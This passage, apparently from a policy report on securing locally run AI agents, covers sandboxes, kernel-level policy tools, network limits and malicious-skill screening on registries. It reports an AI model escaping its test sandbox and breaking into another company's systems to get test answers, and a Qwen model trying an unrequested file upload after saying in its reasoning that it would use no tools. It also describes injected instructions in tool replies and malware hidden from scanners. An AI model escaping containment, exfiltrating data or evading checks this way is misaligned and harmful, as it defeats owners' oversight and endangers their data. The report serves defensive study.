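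Both of these depend on the Windows kernel, the core of the operating system. Contained programs share it with ordinary ones, so a flaw in the kernel could let an agent out. In June Microsoft also planned "micro-VMs", small virtual machines whose boundary the processor helps enforce, because, it said, language models are getting better at escaping sandboxes. The company's current developer page lists only process isolation and session containers.

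The worry about escapes is well founded. Bailey (2026) recounts in *An OpenAI Model Escaped Its Sandbox and Broke Into Another Company* that in July 2026 an OpenAI model broke out of its isolated test environment, exploited unknown software flaws and entered another company's systems to find the answers to its test. Such an escape takes far more skill than most of the 290 reports involved. A model small enough to run at home is less likely to manage it, though these models are also improving quickly. There seems to be no good public estimate of how often sandboxes fail in ordinary use.

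MXC is a toolkit that developers build into their products, so on a home computer it limits only the agents whose developers choose to use it. Other agents still run with all the owner's rights. OpenClaw has adopted MXC, so its gateway and execution nodes can run inside it on Windows, and a companion app handles the set-up. But OpenClaw's licence allows anyone to publish a version without MXC.

The developer also chooses what goes inside the container, which could be the whole agent or just the plug-ins and the code the model writes. In the coding example on Microsoft's *Build and run agents locally on Windows*, the agent runs in the user's own session, and its tool calls can run in containers. The harness then keeps the user's full rights, so an attacker who exploits a flaw in it is already outside the container. Developers also have a commercial reason to write permissive policies, because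 customers complain about blocked files more often than they give credit for prevented thefts.

### Linux sandboxes and OpenShell

Linux has had tools for containing programs for years, and several harnesses use them. Bubblewrap and Docker start a program so that it sees only the folders on a list. Landlock lets a program permanently give up access to files for itself and everything it starts. These tools suit a program whose needs are known in advance. If the agent turns out to need another folder, the harness usually has to restart the command with a looser policy.

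Zhong and colleagues compared the sandboxes that six harnesses provide for shell commands.

| Harness | Sandbox for shell commands |
|---|---|
| Codex CLI | On, with an offer to run outside it if a command fails |
| Cursor | On, with an offer to run outside it if a command fails |
| Claude Code | Off unless the user turns it on |
| Gemini CLI | Off unless the user turns it on |
| Copilot in VS Code | Off unless the user turns it on |
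| OpenCode | None |

There seem to be no public figures on how many users turn on an optional sandbox. The share is probably small, because setting one up takes effort and users don't see the benefit until something goes wrong.

The option to run commands outside the sandbox is also a weak point. Sandboxes often block legitimate work, such as running a test suite or building a project, and poorly fitting sandboxes contributed to 41 of the 290 reports. Each failure produces another permission prompt, which adds to users' fatigue, and some eventually turn the sandbox off. When Zhong and colleagues gave Codex commands with hidden destructive effects, it tried them in its sandbox, hit a restriction and asked whether to run them outside. The prompt showed the command but not what it would destroy.

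OpenShell, NVIDIA's open-source product, also sets limits outside both the model and the harness, and it records what the agent does. It works with open and closed models, so a fully local agent can use it. NVIDIA made it broadly available in September 2026. The Windows version runs on top of MXC and makes Microsoft's containment easier to use. For data centres, NVIDIA adds Sentry, a monitor on a separate processor that the company says can quarantine a straying agent within milliseconds. A gaming PC has no such processor, so its limits depend entirely on the operating system that the agent is running on.

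### A policy for a coding agent

Microsoft illustrates containment with an agent that has to update a website. It needs to change the site's code, and it may need to read the live server's configuration to understand how the site works, but it shouldn't alter that configuration. A fuller policy for the same job might look like this:

| Resource | What the agent may do |
|---|---|
| The website's project folder | Read, change and delete |
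| The live server's configuration | Read only |
| Programming and testing tools | Run |
| All other files, including login keys | Nothing |
| The npm registry and GitHub | Connect |
| All other network addresses | Nothing |

The agent may decide that the quickest fix is to edit the server configuration. Windows blocks the change, whether the attempt comes from a built-in tool, a script or a package the agent has just installed. If that package is malicious and searches the disk for login keys, it can't open them. If it tries to send the website's code to the package author's server, the connection fails.

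The agent can still do plenty of harm within the policy. It can delete the whole project, including work the developer hasn't saved elsewhere. It can install the malicious package, because npm is on the list. It can copy a password out of the configuration it is allowed to read and publish it on GitHub, which is also on the list. And it can plant code in the project that does nothing inside the container but runs with the developer's full rights when she tries out the site herself.

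Zou and colleagues explain why a stricter version of the same policy wouldn't help much. Instructions hidden in a tool's reply are well-formed data and don't break any rules about files or connections. When the agent then writes to a permitted file, the operating system cannot detect that the content came from an attacker.

The 290 reports give a rough idea of how much this matters. Among incidents and demonstrated attacks whose extent was known, 42% caused harm outside the project folder: 15% to system files, 14% to the user's other files and 13% to secrets. The other 58% happened inside the folder where the agent was supposed to be working, so even perfectly confining the agent to that folder would have left them possible. Confinement would still have been worthwhile, because the cases outside the folder include wiped drives and erased home folders, while version control can often restore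 a project.

For harm inside the boundary, Zhong and colleagues propose making changes reversible. Their system, YoloFS, is a layer in the Linux kernel between the agent and the disk. Like Caper, the system that ran commands in an isolated copy, it lets a command run before anyone judges it. YoloFS keeps every change provisional until the user accepts it at the end of the session, and the agent can't accept changes for her. After each command, it gives the agent a list of the files that changed, so the agent can undo a step. Reading a secret can't be undone, so YoloFS asks the user before a program opens a sensitive path.

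YoloFS was tested on 11 tasks in which a routine command did hidden damage, such as a code formatter that also deleted documentation. Claude Code on its own failed 10 and stopped to ask the user in the other. With YoloFS, Claude Code noticed and reversed the damage in 8. In the other 3, it considered the changes normal and left them for the user to accept or reject. In one of these, it had seen a script delete the source code. On 112 routine file tasks, YoloFS matched Claude Code's success rate and reduced interruptions from 0.9 to 0.4 per task.

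The 11 projects had only 10 to 41 lines of code each, so the unexpected changes were easy to spot. In a real session, the final list might include hundreds of files, and the user would be tempted to accept it without reading it. But the user would be making one decision about actual effects, and everything would still be recoverable.

### Who can write the rules

A policy like the one in the table assumes that somebody knows in advance what the job requires. *ActPlane* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examines how often that is true in 64 popular software projects with instruction files, where developers tell coding agents how to behave. Of the 2,116 statements in those files, 64% were policies, meaning that they required, forbade or set conditions on something the agent might do. Software could in principle check 83% of these policies from the agent's actions on the system or the contents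 of its files. The other policies concerned things like the agent explaining its reasoning.

Of the policies that software could check, 74% depended on context that nobody could fill in beforehand. An operating system can't enforce "Run the full test suite before committing" until someone specifies which command runs the tests. Most of these policies required knowledge of the project, and about 9% depended on the current task, such as a ban on updating software "without approval". Some also depended on the order of events. Checking a rule about testing before committing, for example, requires knowing whether the tests ran and whether the code has changed since. Four fifths of the projects had at least one policy of this kind.

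So neither Microsoft nor the developer of a general-purpose harness can write one policy that suits everybody. They can write broad ones, such as "stay out of the folder with the login keys", and those cover some of the worst cases. Detailed rules require knowledge of the project, so Zheng and colleagues suggest that the agent write them. In ActPlane, the agent turns instructions into precise rules, and a small program inside the Linux kernel enforces them. The agent may add restrictions but can't loosen any that its owner loaded before the agent started. A hijacked agent could write useless rules, but the owner's rules would still apply to it.

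ActPlane can also follow information from one program to another. When a program reads a file of secrets, the kernel labels the program, and the label passes to the files it writes and the programs it starts. If a labelled program later tries to connect to an outside server, a rule against sending out labelled data stops it. An ordinary sandbox can forbid reading the file or using the network, but it can't allow each separately and forbid only the combination.

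For the main test, Zheng and colleagues took 38 rules from the real projects and had a model write five realistic work sessions for each. One session broke the rule directly, one broke it through a script, one broke it through something that looked harmless, and two obeyed it. The agent ran on Qwen3.6 27B, a model that fits on a good gaming graphics card.

| Check | Violations corrected (of 114) | Permitted sessions disrupted (of 76) |
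|---|---|---|
| A language model reviewing each tool call | 44 | 28 |
| Fixed text patterns | 38 | 28 |
| FIDES, which tracks data between tool calls | 41 | 24 |
| ActPlane with bare refusals | 27 | 1 |
| ActPlane with explanations | 86 | 18 |

The three harness-level checks did about as well as ActPlane on direct violations, but they caught almost none of the violations hidden behind a harmless-looking command, as one would expect from the argument for limits set by the operating system.

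The results also show why enforcement alone isn't enough. When ActPlane refused actions without explaining why, it detected about three quarters of the violations, nearly as many as with explanations. But the agent corrected its mistake in less than a third of those cases, because an error such as "operation not permitted" didn't explain what it had done wrong. Existing sandboxes return the same kind of error.

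ActPlane still missed almost a quarter of the violations and disrupted almost a quarter of the permitted sessions. Most of the disruption came from rules the model had written too broadly. When Zheng and colleagues let the model revise its rules based on the misses, detection rose to 95%, but they measured that partly on the same sessions the model had learned from. On a separate set of 361 personal-assistant tasks, with rules that an agent wrote beforehand, ActPlane prevented 74% of the unsafe behaviour that occurred without it. ActPlane slowed agent work by 1.9% and a much heavier workload by at most 8.4%.

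The harness or the agent can therefore write the rules, because it has the context, and the operating system can enforce them. The owner's own broad prohibitions should take priority, because they are the only rules that still hold if the agent has turned against her.

### The upload to Beijing

Home users are less familiar with network limits than with file permissions, but a case from October 2026 shows why a fully local agent needs network limits. Cohere's *Concerning behavior from a popular open-weight AI model* describes a security test of Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, a downloadable Alibaba model, in a closed sandbox. The model tried to send a file to a storage server in Beijing just after writing in its reasoning that it would use no tools.

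Cohere, a Canadian AI company, asked Alibaba's Qwen3.8 model to write a rule for detecting malicious downloads. According to Constantin (2026), in *Cohere says Alibaba’s Qwen3.8 tried to upload a file to Beijing*, the model instead listed the files in a temporary folder, checked which transfer programs the machine had and read its network settings. It then tried to upload a short test string to Alibaba's cloud, but failed because the sandbox had no route to the internet. Cohere pointed out that the upload would have gone through before anyone noticed on a developer's laptop with a normal connection.

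The behaviour appeared in fewer than one call in 100,000, and the same prompt produced a normal answer when Cohere ran it again. Cohere couldn't tell whether the behaviour was deliberate. According to Bot Mutiny's *Cohere Says Alibaba's Qwen3.8 Model Tried to Upload a File* (2026), researchers whom TechCrunch consulted thought it was probably a quirk of training. Сизов (2026), in *ШІ модель Qwen від Alibaba намагалася надіслати файл до Пекіна з Канади*, explains that companies train agents in thousands of simulated work environments, and that the model could have learned the habit if Alibaba's environments regularly saved files to Alibaba's cloud.

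Cohere also reported higher figures from a test in which it gave the model the beginning of its own network command to complete. Between 23% and 36% of the completions went to the internal address from which cloud servers fetch their temporary access keys. Critics objected that this steers the model towards the behaviour, and they are right that the test is a poor measure of how often the model would do it unprompted, for which the figure of one in 100,000 is a better guide. Cohere also competes with Alibaba for business customers, though one of its founders acknowledged that Cohere's own models pick up strange habits in training too.

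A training quirk seems the more likely explanation, because the string was only a placeholder and a deliberate channel would be unlikely to lead straight to the maker's own cloud.

In *Your local model can't reach the internet. Its tools can*, Bartlett (2026) writes for people who run models at home. Bartlett argues that because the model only returns text, the risk begins when a harness acts on that text with tools that have the owner's network connection. Bartlett recommends putting the tools in a container with no route out, or behind a firewall that allows only listed addresses.

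He also found this easy to get wrong. Two standard Linux settings for cutting off the network, applied without administrator rights, failed to stop his test agent from reaching the internet, and only one of them left a line in the log. His first firewall rule did stop the agent, but it also interfered with every other user's connections for about six hours before he noticed. He advises owners to try a connection from inside the container before trusting the configuration. Few people who install an agent for routine office work will do that, which is a good reason for the harness or the operating system to supply a tested default.

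A short list of allowed network addresses suits a coding agent better than a general assistant. The invoice agent needs access to the bank, the owner's email, and perhaps any supplier's website. Once it can send email, it can send her files to anyone, because a firewall that allows the mail server can't control who receives the messages.

### Work computers and home computers

An employer can require containment on work computers. Many firms manage their Windows machines through Intune, a Microsoft service that lets administrators set rules for every device at once. According to *Microsoft's AI-Powered Windows Strategy* (Millward, 2026), when MXC reached general release in October, Microsoft planned to add Intune policies for it "soon", and only for agents that had MXC built in.

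Since November, Microsoft's tools have also been able to find 60 kinds of local agent on a company's Windows machines, including Claude Code, Codex and GitHub Copilot, and administrators can restrict the ones they haven't approved (summarised in ThreatRoundup's *Microsoft Wants to Police the AI Agents on Your Windows PCs*, 2026). This addresses the opt-in problem, because administrators can keep agents that don't support containment off the machine. Administrators may also learn things about their staff from these tools, which raises a separate question of privacy.

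A list of known agents can miss modified ones, because anyone can rename or rewrite an open-source harness and the new copy may not match any of the 60 kinds. Employers can close much of that gap by allowing only approved programs to run, an older technique that doesn't require anyone to recognise an agent. This works because employees are not the administrators of their work machines.

At home, the owner usually sets the limits herself. She decides whether to install an agent that supports MXC, which folders to share and whether to keep the container on, and she can change her mind at any time. With good defaults, this arrangement is a reasonable protection against errors and outside attacks, but it does almost nothing to stop an owner who wants to commit fraud. To send fake invoices to five hundred companies, an agent needs a folder of documents and permission to send email, the same access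 it would need to send real ones.

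## The case for screening packages and add-ons at the registry

Few owners write their agent's add-ons. A skill for reading scanned invoices, for example, would probably come from ClawHub, and any program bundled with it may install packages from npm or PyPI. The owner can't realistically read all that code. The registry's operator can inspect each upload once for everyone, and removing a bad one protects anyone who would have installed it later, whichever harness or model they use.

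The registry operator can check who publishers are, require them to sign their uploads, scan the contents, delay new releases, take bad ones down and, in principle, disable copies that people have already installed.

Downloads are concentrated enough to make careful review look feasible. Xiong and Zhang (2026), in *After the Party*, counted 65,175 skills on ClawHub on 22 June 2026. The most popular 1% accounted for 21% of downloads and the top 10% for 47%, so a team that read the 650 or so most popular skills would cover about a fifth of downloads. Users aren't doing much reviewing themselves, as 78% of listings had neither stars nor comments.

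The argument's weakness is that nobody has to use a registry that screens. *Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs* (Yang, Ying and colleagues, 2026) lists SkillsMP, an index of more than four million skill files, among the sites that run no scanner. An agent can also load a skill from anywhere, since a skill can be just a folder with a text file in it.

### ClawHub's first wave

ClawHub started with very little screening. In early 2026 a publisher needed only a file of instructions and an account more than a week old, and nobody verified the publisher's identity, according to *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026).

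On 1 February the security company Koi published an audit of all 2,857 skills then on the site. *ClawHavoc 341 Malicious Clawedbot Skills Found by the Bot They Were Targeting* (2026) reported that 341 of them (12%) were malicious and attributed 335 of those to a single campaign. These skills posed as cryptocurrency trackers, YouTube summarisers and similar tools, and their instructions had the user first install another program, which stole passwords and other credentials.

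Later counts were higher. By 5 February the Chinese security company Antiy had traced at least 1,184 malicious skills to twelve accounts, one of which had published 677. Koi's count reached 824 by 16 February, when ClawHub had more than 10,700 skills.

These totals partly reflect how often attackers uploaded the same thing. *Technical Report* (2026) notes that attackers republish a malicious skill under new names and new accounts, and it counts each copy separately. Yang and colleagues removed the duplicates from 703 malicious ClawHub skills that another project, *MalSkillBench* (2026), had collected. Only 193 remained, and after reading them, Yang and colleagues judged 148 to be intentionally malicious. The copies still mattered to users, because hundreds of listings under different names made it easier to pick a bad one. But they also made cleanup easier, since banning one account could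 remove several hundred skills.

Ordinary antivirus software was poorly suited to finding these skills. VirusTotal, a Google-owned service, runs files through dozens of antivirus engines and already checks files on the model hub Hugging Face. Its *From Automation to Infection* (2026) describes a fake finance skill that no engine flagged. The skill contained almost no code, only instructions to download some. VirusTotal therefore had a Gemini model read each skill and describe what it would actually do, a feature it calls Code Insight.

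About a week after Koi's report, ClawHub began sending every upload to VirusTotal. OpenClaw describes the procedure:

1. ClawHub bundles the skill's files and computes a fingerprint of the bundle. If VirusTotal has already analysed an identical bundle, it returns the existing verdict.
2. Otherwise ClawHub uploads the bundle, and Code Insight reads the instructions and any scripts that come with them.
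3. ClawHub approves a skill automatically if the verdict is benign. It adds a warning to a suspicious skill but leaves it available, and it blocks downloads of a malicious one.
4. VirusTotal scans every active skill again each day, in case a clean one has turned malicious.

OpenClaw warned from the start that a carefully worded instruction to the agent could get past all this.

### What got through afterwards

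Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, studied ClawHub from February to May 2026 and found five malicious skills that the scanners hadn't blocked. Two, published on 17 May, installed password-stealing software on Macs. They used the same false "prerequisite" as more than 300 of the skills in Koi's audit, yet ClawHub's checks passed one and gave no verdict on the other. A third had so much filler in one file that many scanners would skip that file as too large. Another company had exposed that skill in March, but people could still download it in mid-May.

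The remaining two made money for their publishers, one by steering users to financial products that paid a commission and the other by pooling users' cryptocurrency to push up the price of a token. Neither looks much like conventional malware. ClawHub deleted all five after Unit 42 reported them.

Unit 42 was looking for interesting cases and doesn't say how many skills it checked, so its five examples can't show how common malicious skills are. *From Instructions to Exploits* (2026) gives a better idea of scale. It analysed a snapshot of 66,157 ClawHub skills from 20 April, and its reviewers confirmed 627 as malicious. Two publishers were responsible for 88% of these. VirusTotal had exposed the larger of the two in February, so the snapshot may well include skills that ClawHub had already removed.

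*ClawHub Security Signals* (Koc, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) gives the registry's own verdicts on 67,453 skills as of 31 May. ClawHub had judged 206 of them malicious. A language model made nearly all of these judgments from the scanners' results and information about the publisher. The researchers, who work at the OpenClaw Foundation and NVIDIA, warn against treating the judgments as the truth.

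| Count | Skills covered | Judged malicious | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Koi, 1 February | 2,857 | 341 | 11.9% |
| Koi, 16 February | over 10,700 | 824 | under 8% |
| *From Instructions to Exploits*, 20 April | 66,157 | 627 | 0.9% |
| Koc and colleagues, 31 May | 67,453 | 206 | 0.3% |

The methods differ too much for the table to show a precise trend, but the share of malicious skills clearly fell a long way. The scanner explains at most part of the drop, because some of it is due to takedowns and some to the thousands of ordinary skills that people published in March and April.

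An independent academic scan suggests a similar order of magnitude. Etteib, Lunghi and Bissyandé (2026), in *Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention*, ran their own detector over 30,228 ClawHub skills and confirmed 48 as malicious, or about 0.16%. This is a minimum, since the detector misses some malicious skills and the reviewers couldn't agree on many of the skills it flagged.

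The number of people who installed the skills that got through is harder to estimate. Xiong and Zhang report that the median ClawHub skill had 515 downloads by June, so even an obscure malicious skill could have reached a few hundred machines. But download counts are unreliable, because the February attackers inflated theirs to appear above legitimate skills.

### How accurate the scanners are

Xiong and Zhang compared ClawHub's scanners with human judgment. Two reviewers with security experience read 180 skills from a pool of 276 without seeing the scanners' results. They marked a skill if it raised a definite concern that deserved a human look, which is a much broader test than whether the skill was malicious. When the results were weighted to represent the whole pool, VirusTotal had flagged 25% of the skills the reviewers would mark, and about half of its flags matched their judgment.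 A scanner based on a language model had flagged 61% of the skills they would mark. The reviewers would have marked 24% of the skills that all three scanners passed.

Laboratory tests give very different results. Yang and colleagues tested six detectors on a mixture of real and artificial skills. The best of those in use at a registry, Cisco's skill-scanner with a Qwen model, missed 4.9% of the malicious skills and wrongly flagged 17.8% of the harmless ones. Etteib and colleagues found that Cisco's scanner caught only 10 of 65 malicious skills from real marketplaces, and that NVIDIA's SkillSpector caught 13.

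Much of the gap probably comes from how the teams ran the scanners and chose the skills. Etteib and colleagues describe both products as keyword scanners, but each can also use a language model, and Cisco's did in the better result. In *MalSkillBench*, adding a language model raised the share of malicious skills that Cisco's scanner caught from 36% to 93%. Etteib and colleagues also sampled from skills that their own system had flagged, which puts any other detector at a disadvantage.

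The scanners also look for different things. In the data from Koc and colleagues, 82% of flagged skills were flagged by only one of the three scanners. SkillSpector flagged almost half the registry but only 14 of the 206 skills that ClawHub judged malicious, because it mainly looks for skills that request too much power or don't disclose what they do. One skill rated "suspicious" was a television remote control from a known OpenClaw maintainer.

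Yang and colleagues explain many of the false alarms in a similar way. The detectors flag a sensitive operation, such as reading a password, without checking whether the skill needs it. A skill that fetches the owner's bank statements, for example, might need a password and be wrongly flagged for reading it. In many of the misses, the detector found the malicious instruction but rated it as minor or dismissed it in a second review.

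### Why most alarms can be false

A scanner's usefulness also depends on what share of uploads are malicious. Suppose a scanner catches 90% of malicious skills, wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones, and checks 10,000 uploads.

Suppose a registry receives 10,000 skills, and its scanner catches 90% of the malicious ones but also flags 1% of the harmless ones. If 12% of the uploads are malicious, as in Koi's first audit, the scanner catches 1,080 of the 1,200 malicious skills and flags 88 of the 8,800 harmless ones, so about 92% of the skills it flags are malicious. If only 0.1% are malicious, the same scanner catches 9 of the 10 malicious skills and flags about 100 of the 9,990 harmless ones, so only about 8% of the skills it flags are malicious.

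The share of alarms that are correct is *pc* / (*pc* + (1 − *p*)*w*), where *p* is the share of uploads that are malicious, *c* is the share of malicious uploads that the scanner catches, and *w* is the share of harmless uploads that it wrongly flags. The next table applies this formula to the imaginary scanner and to two that Yang and colleagues measured. The second, skill-vetter, is a community tool that no registry in their survey uses. It missed 7.0% of malicious skills and wrongly flagged 6.3% of harmless ones.

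| Scanner | Alarms that are right if 12% are malicious | If 0.3% are | If 0.1% are |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illustrative (catches 90%, wrongly flags 1%) | 92% | 21% | 8% |
| skill-vetter | 67% | 4% | 1.5% |
| Cisco's skill-scanner | 42% | 1.6% | 0.5% |

If 0.3% of skills are malicious, as ClawHub's own verdicts suggest, more than 95% of the alarms from either real scanner would be false. These figures are rough, because harmless skills in a test collection may be harder or easier to judge than typical uploads. But warnings are common on ClawHub. SkillSpector advises against installing 45.8% of the skills there, and the registry labels 37.8% suspicious.

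A registry does better to use a scanner to choose which skills people review than to block or label everything the scanner flags. Blocking every flagged skill would remove a large part of the catalogue, and publishers would soon leave. If the registry only attaches warnings, users see them on more than a third of listings and learn to ignore them, much as they do with permission prompts. *From Instructions to Exploits* used a scanner to narrow 66,157 skills to 2,473. The team ran each of those to see what it did, and reviewers then confirmed a quarter of them as malicious. A small paid staff could manage this work, though it would be a lot to ask of volunteers every week.

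### Harmful material hosted elsewhere

A scanner can examine only what the publisher uploads, so it can miss malware hosted elsewhere. Soon after ClawHub began scanning, OpenSourceMalware's *Malicious ClawHub Skills Use External Websites to Hide in Plain Sight* described 40 skills that contained no malicious code. Each contained instructions to install a tool from an outside website, which hosted the malware. VirusTotal's scan passed them. The company hosting the website had taken it offline by 9 February, which disarmed all 40 skills at once.

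Outside material can also change after the scan. Unit 42 found one skill that downloaded a list of financial products each time someone used it. Its publisher could alter the agent's recommendations at any time by editing that list. Rescanning the skill daily wouldn't reveal the change, because the skill itself stayed the same.

Rejecting every skill that fetches something from the internet would exclude many legitimate ones, since Xiong and Zhang found signs of network access in 57% of the ClawHub skills they could read. A more practical rule would require publishers to list the addresses a skill needs, so that containment on the user's machine could block all others. This would have stopped a skill from contacting an undeclared server, but it wouldn't have stopped the financial adviser, whose publisher would have declared the address.

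### When the publisher is genuine

Identity checks work well against impostors. In June 2026 the company Manifold Security reported 23 ClawHub add-ons whose names began with "@OpenClaw/" or "@ClawHub/" but that came from unrelated publishers. *Scope Squatting on ClawHub Exposes AI Supply Chain Risks* (Underhill, 2026) calls this scope squatting. There was no evidence that any of the add-ons contained malicious code. ClawHub tightened its naming rules the same day and removed all 23 within two days, according to *ClawHub插件市场现23个冒名官方技能*, an AI-written DoNews news brief.

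Such checks do nothing when an attacker takes over a genuine publisher's account, which has been a serious problem on npm. In September 2025 a worm known as Shai-Hulud stole login tokens from programmers' machines and used them to publish infected versions of their packages, which then spread the worm to other programmers' machines. GitHub, which runs npm, removed more than 500 packages. It then shortened the life of publishing tokens, required stronger sign-in and encouraged "trusted publishing", which PyPI had introduced in 2023. Under this system, the service that builds a package proves to the registry which project it is working for and receives a token that soon expires, so the publisher keeps no long-lived token that a worm could steal.

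An attack in September 2026 shows the limits of that protection. The attackers hijacked two packages from MemTensor, a maker of memory software for AI agents: an OpenClaw plug-in on npm and a library on PyPI. ClawBeat's *Compromised MemTensor Packages Deliver sckit Credential Stealer via npm and PyPI* (2026) reports that the attackers obtained the publishing tokens through the company's automated release system. The plug-in stole credentials when the agent's gateway started or when the agent looked something up in its memory. Trusted publishing makes tokens harder to steal, but someone who controls the release system can still use it to publish malware in the project's name.

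A signature shows that the holder of a certain key approved a file and that nobody has changed it since. Build provenance records which source code and build system produced a package. Both make a swapped file easy to detect and help investigators work out what happened, but neither shows that the code is safe. In June 2026, signing was still a proposal at ClawHub.

Since July 2026 an attacker has exploited this gap by publishing "improved" copies of popular skills for coding agents. ThreatRoundup's *Fake ‘Improved’ Claude Skills Are Planting a Windows Trojan* (2026) explains that each copy contains a genuine, correctly signed updater for the text editor Notepad++, which loads a malicious file from the same folder when it runs. In late November one of these skills was still available on skills.sh, a registry run by the web company Vercel, and had passed three separate security audits.

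In August 2026 the security company Zenity Labs described a campaign on skills.sh in which attackers copied existing skills, left the copies harmless while people installed them, and later added instructions to steal credentials. TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* reports that one family of these skills had more than 1.7 million installs, although that figure counts repeated installs by the same people and doesn't show how many people had credentials stolen.

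A registry can check each update as strictly as a first upload and hold it for a few days, which gives researchers time to examine it before most users have it. Some installers already let users set their own delay. pnpm, for example, can refuse npm packages below a chosen age. Delays also hold up urgent security fixes, so a registry needs a faster route for those, and attackers will try to use it. A delay helps only if someone examines the new version during the wait.

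### Takedowns and the copies left behind

Takedowns can be quick once someone reports a problem. On 2 February 2026 a researcher at the security company Snyk identified a fake skill named "clawhub", and it was gone the next day. By then it had been downloaded 7,743 times. The malicious skill that remained available from March to mid-May shows that a public warning doesn't always reach the people who run the registry. The record looks better over a longer period. *From Instructions to Exploits* checked the registry again on 15 July and could still find only 23 of the 627 malicious skills, all of which ClawHub had labelled malicious or suspicious.

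Other copies of a skill can survive after the original is gone. In February ClawHub kept a public backup on GitHub. OpenSourceMalware found that removed skills stayed in the backup and that many people copied the whole collection for their own use. The backup has since gone offline. The fake "improved" skills were still in 487 public repositories on 26 November, after the original account had disappeared.

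Programming languages have the same difficulty. *Beyond Takedown* (2026) studied malicious modules for the language Go, whose tools normally download code through a central server that keeps its own copies. That server could still supply malicious modules after their repositories had disappeared from GitHub. A takedown therefore has to cover every service that distributes the package, and the operators of those services need a way to alert one another.

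Copies on users' machines are the hardest to reach. After Vercel and Microsoft removed the skills that Zenity reported, anyone who had already installed one still had to delete it by hand. ClawHub's daily rescans have the same limitation because they can change the listing but not the folder on the owner's computer.

A harness could close much of this gap by downloading a list of withdrawn skills each day and disabling any installed skill that appears on it. Koi offers something similar in Clawdex, a skill that checks an owner's installed add-ons against Koi's database, but owners have to know about it and install it. The check would protect many more people if harnesses ran it by default. It should match on more than names and exact fingerprints, because attackers change both. Disabling a skill doesn't undo a theft, so the harness should also clearly tell the owner to change her passwords.

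### Mistakes and misuse

Registries can do much less to prevent agent errors such as the double payment. Screening can catch some carelessly written skills. In February The Hacker News reported on an analysis of 3,984 ClawHub skills, of which 283 had flaws that exposed passwords or other credentials. Fixing such skills would prevent some accidents, but not those caused by the agent misunderstanding its task.

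Registries are well placed to contain one kind of agent error. Language models sometimes invent the name of a package, and an agent may try to install it. If no such package exists, the installation fails and little harm is done, but if an attacker has guessed the name and registered it, the agent installs malware. A registry can make this attack harder by reserving names that models often invent and by examining new packages before anyone can install them.

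A registry can mostly just make it less convenient for owners to misuse their agents. ClawHub labelled a browser skill "malicious" that openly advertised ways around websites' bot defences, even though it posed no obvious danger to the person installing it. Someone determined to have that skill could find it elsewhere or ask their agent to write one. The fake invoices need only an ordinary email skill, which no registry would have a reason to remove.

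## The case for control where models are downloaded

The owner of a fully local agent will probably download its model from Hugging Face or the Ollama library, and that download is the last good chance for anyone else to influence which model she runs.

A model hub can protect the person downloading a model, because model files can carry malicious code, much as ClawHub skills can. It can also protect other people from what the model would help that person do. An owner who wants help breaking the law will welcome protection from malicious code but avoid any hub that protects other people from what she could do with the model.

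*Moderating Model Marketplaces* (Gorwa and Veale, 2024) describes how Hugging Face handled GPT-4chan, a language model trained on posts from a message board known for far-right hate. A YouTuber uploaded the model in 2022, when the company had no content policy that covered it. The chief executive offered to leave it up if the uploader added warnings and switched off the demo that let visitors try it in a browser, but staff later blocked access altogether. One user objected that a model is only a tool. Gorwa and Veale argue that models are harder to moderate than videos or posts partly because people can use the same kind of file for targeted harassment or for research into detecting hate speech.

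### What a hub can do

Hubs have several measures available, and most of them serve only one of the two jobs.

| Measure | How it works | Whom it mainly protects |
|---|---|---|
| File scanning | The hub searches uploads for malicious code | The downloader |
| Labels | The model's page shows scan results or warnings | The downloader |
| Licence | The terms of use forbid certain purposes | Other people |
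| Gating | Users must accept conditions or wait for approval before downloading | Other people |
| Search demotion | The file stays up but the hub stops showing it in searches | Other people |
| Takedown | The hub removes a file or an account | Both |

Gating and licences are weaker than they sound. On Hugging Face, the uploader normally decides whether to gate a model, so the person setting the conditions may be the one advertising it for hacking. Any approved user can also re-upload the file without a gate. A licence works only if somebody enforces it. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025) found that operators of web applications built on uncensored models were breaking the licence terms of at least a quarter of the open models they used.

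### Model files that carry code

A model is mostly a long list of numbers, but the software that loads it also needs instructions for arranging them. Some file formats store those instructions as a program that runs when someone opens the file, and an attacker can put a malicious program there instead.

*On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (Digregorio, Di Gennaro et al., 2025) compared five hubs and found that only Hugging Face documented any scanning of uploads. Hugging Face runs an antivirus program, a scanner for the riskiest format, and scanners from two security companies. The model's page shows the most severe verdict, or "Safe" if no scanner found a problem. By April 2025, one of the two companies had scanned 1.41 million repositories and flagged unsafe or suspicious content in 51,700 models.

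That figure probably includes many false alarms, and the scanners also miss some attacks. With Hugging Face's permission, Digregorio and colleagues uploaded attacks on six flaws they had found in two popular programs for saving and loading models. The flaws had been public for several weeks. Hugging Face labelled three of the files "Unsafe" and two "Safe", and the scan of the sixth never finished. It also labelled two harmless models "Unsafe" because they contained a kind of component that can hold code.

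The two dangerous files passed because no scanner supported their format. A "safe" label can therefore mean that a file could not be scanned, and labeling such files "not scanned" would fix this with almost no effort. The wording matters because users rely on it. In a small survey by the same team, 39 of 53 people who share or load models said that using a hub such as Hugging Face would make them more comfortable.

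Owners of local agents are somewhat less exposed than these results suggest, because most of them download compressed files that hold parameters and settings rather than programs. A flaw in the software that opens these files can still let an attacker in.

A scan of the file also can't detect harmful behaviour encoded in the model's parameters. Only running the model could have revealed the attempted upload to Beijing that Cohere reported, and behaviour that rare would probably not show up in a short test.

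### Counting uncensored models

Protecting other people depends mostly on what hubs do about uncensored models. In 2025, Lin and colleagues tried to count these models on Hugging Face. Testing every model was impractical, so they mapped which models people had derived from which others, and with what data. Starting from known examples, they identified 11,598 uncensored models among 17,104. They tested a random sample of 84, and all were uncensored.

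The total includes models that never had safety training. One of these, Mistral-7B-v0.1, had more than 19 million downloads, and most people who downloaded it were probably not looking for a model without safeguards. The study found that a third of the uncensored models had spread to five other platforms and Hugging Face intervened only when users reported a model.

10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (September 2026) covers only models from which someone deliberately removed the safeguards. The company searched Hugging Face for dozens of keywords, went through everything known producers had published, and found 17,727 candidates dating from January 2024 to early March 2026. GPT-5 sorted them into 3,471 original uncensored models, 8,164 compressed copies, some smaller categories and a large number of false hits. Nobody checked GPT-5's sorting against human judgment, so the totals are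 approximate.

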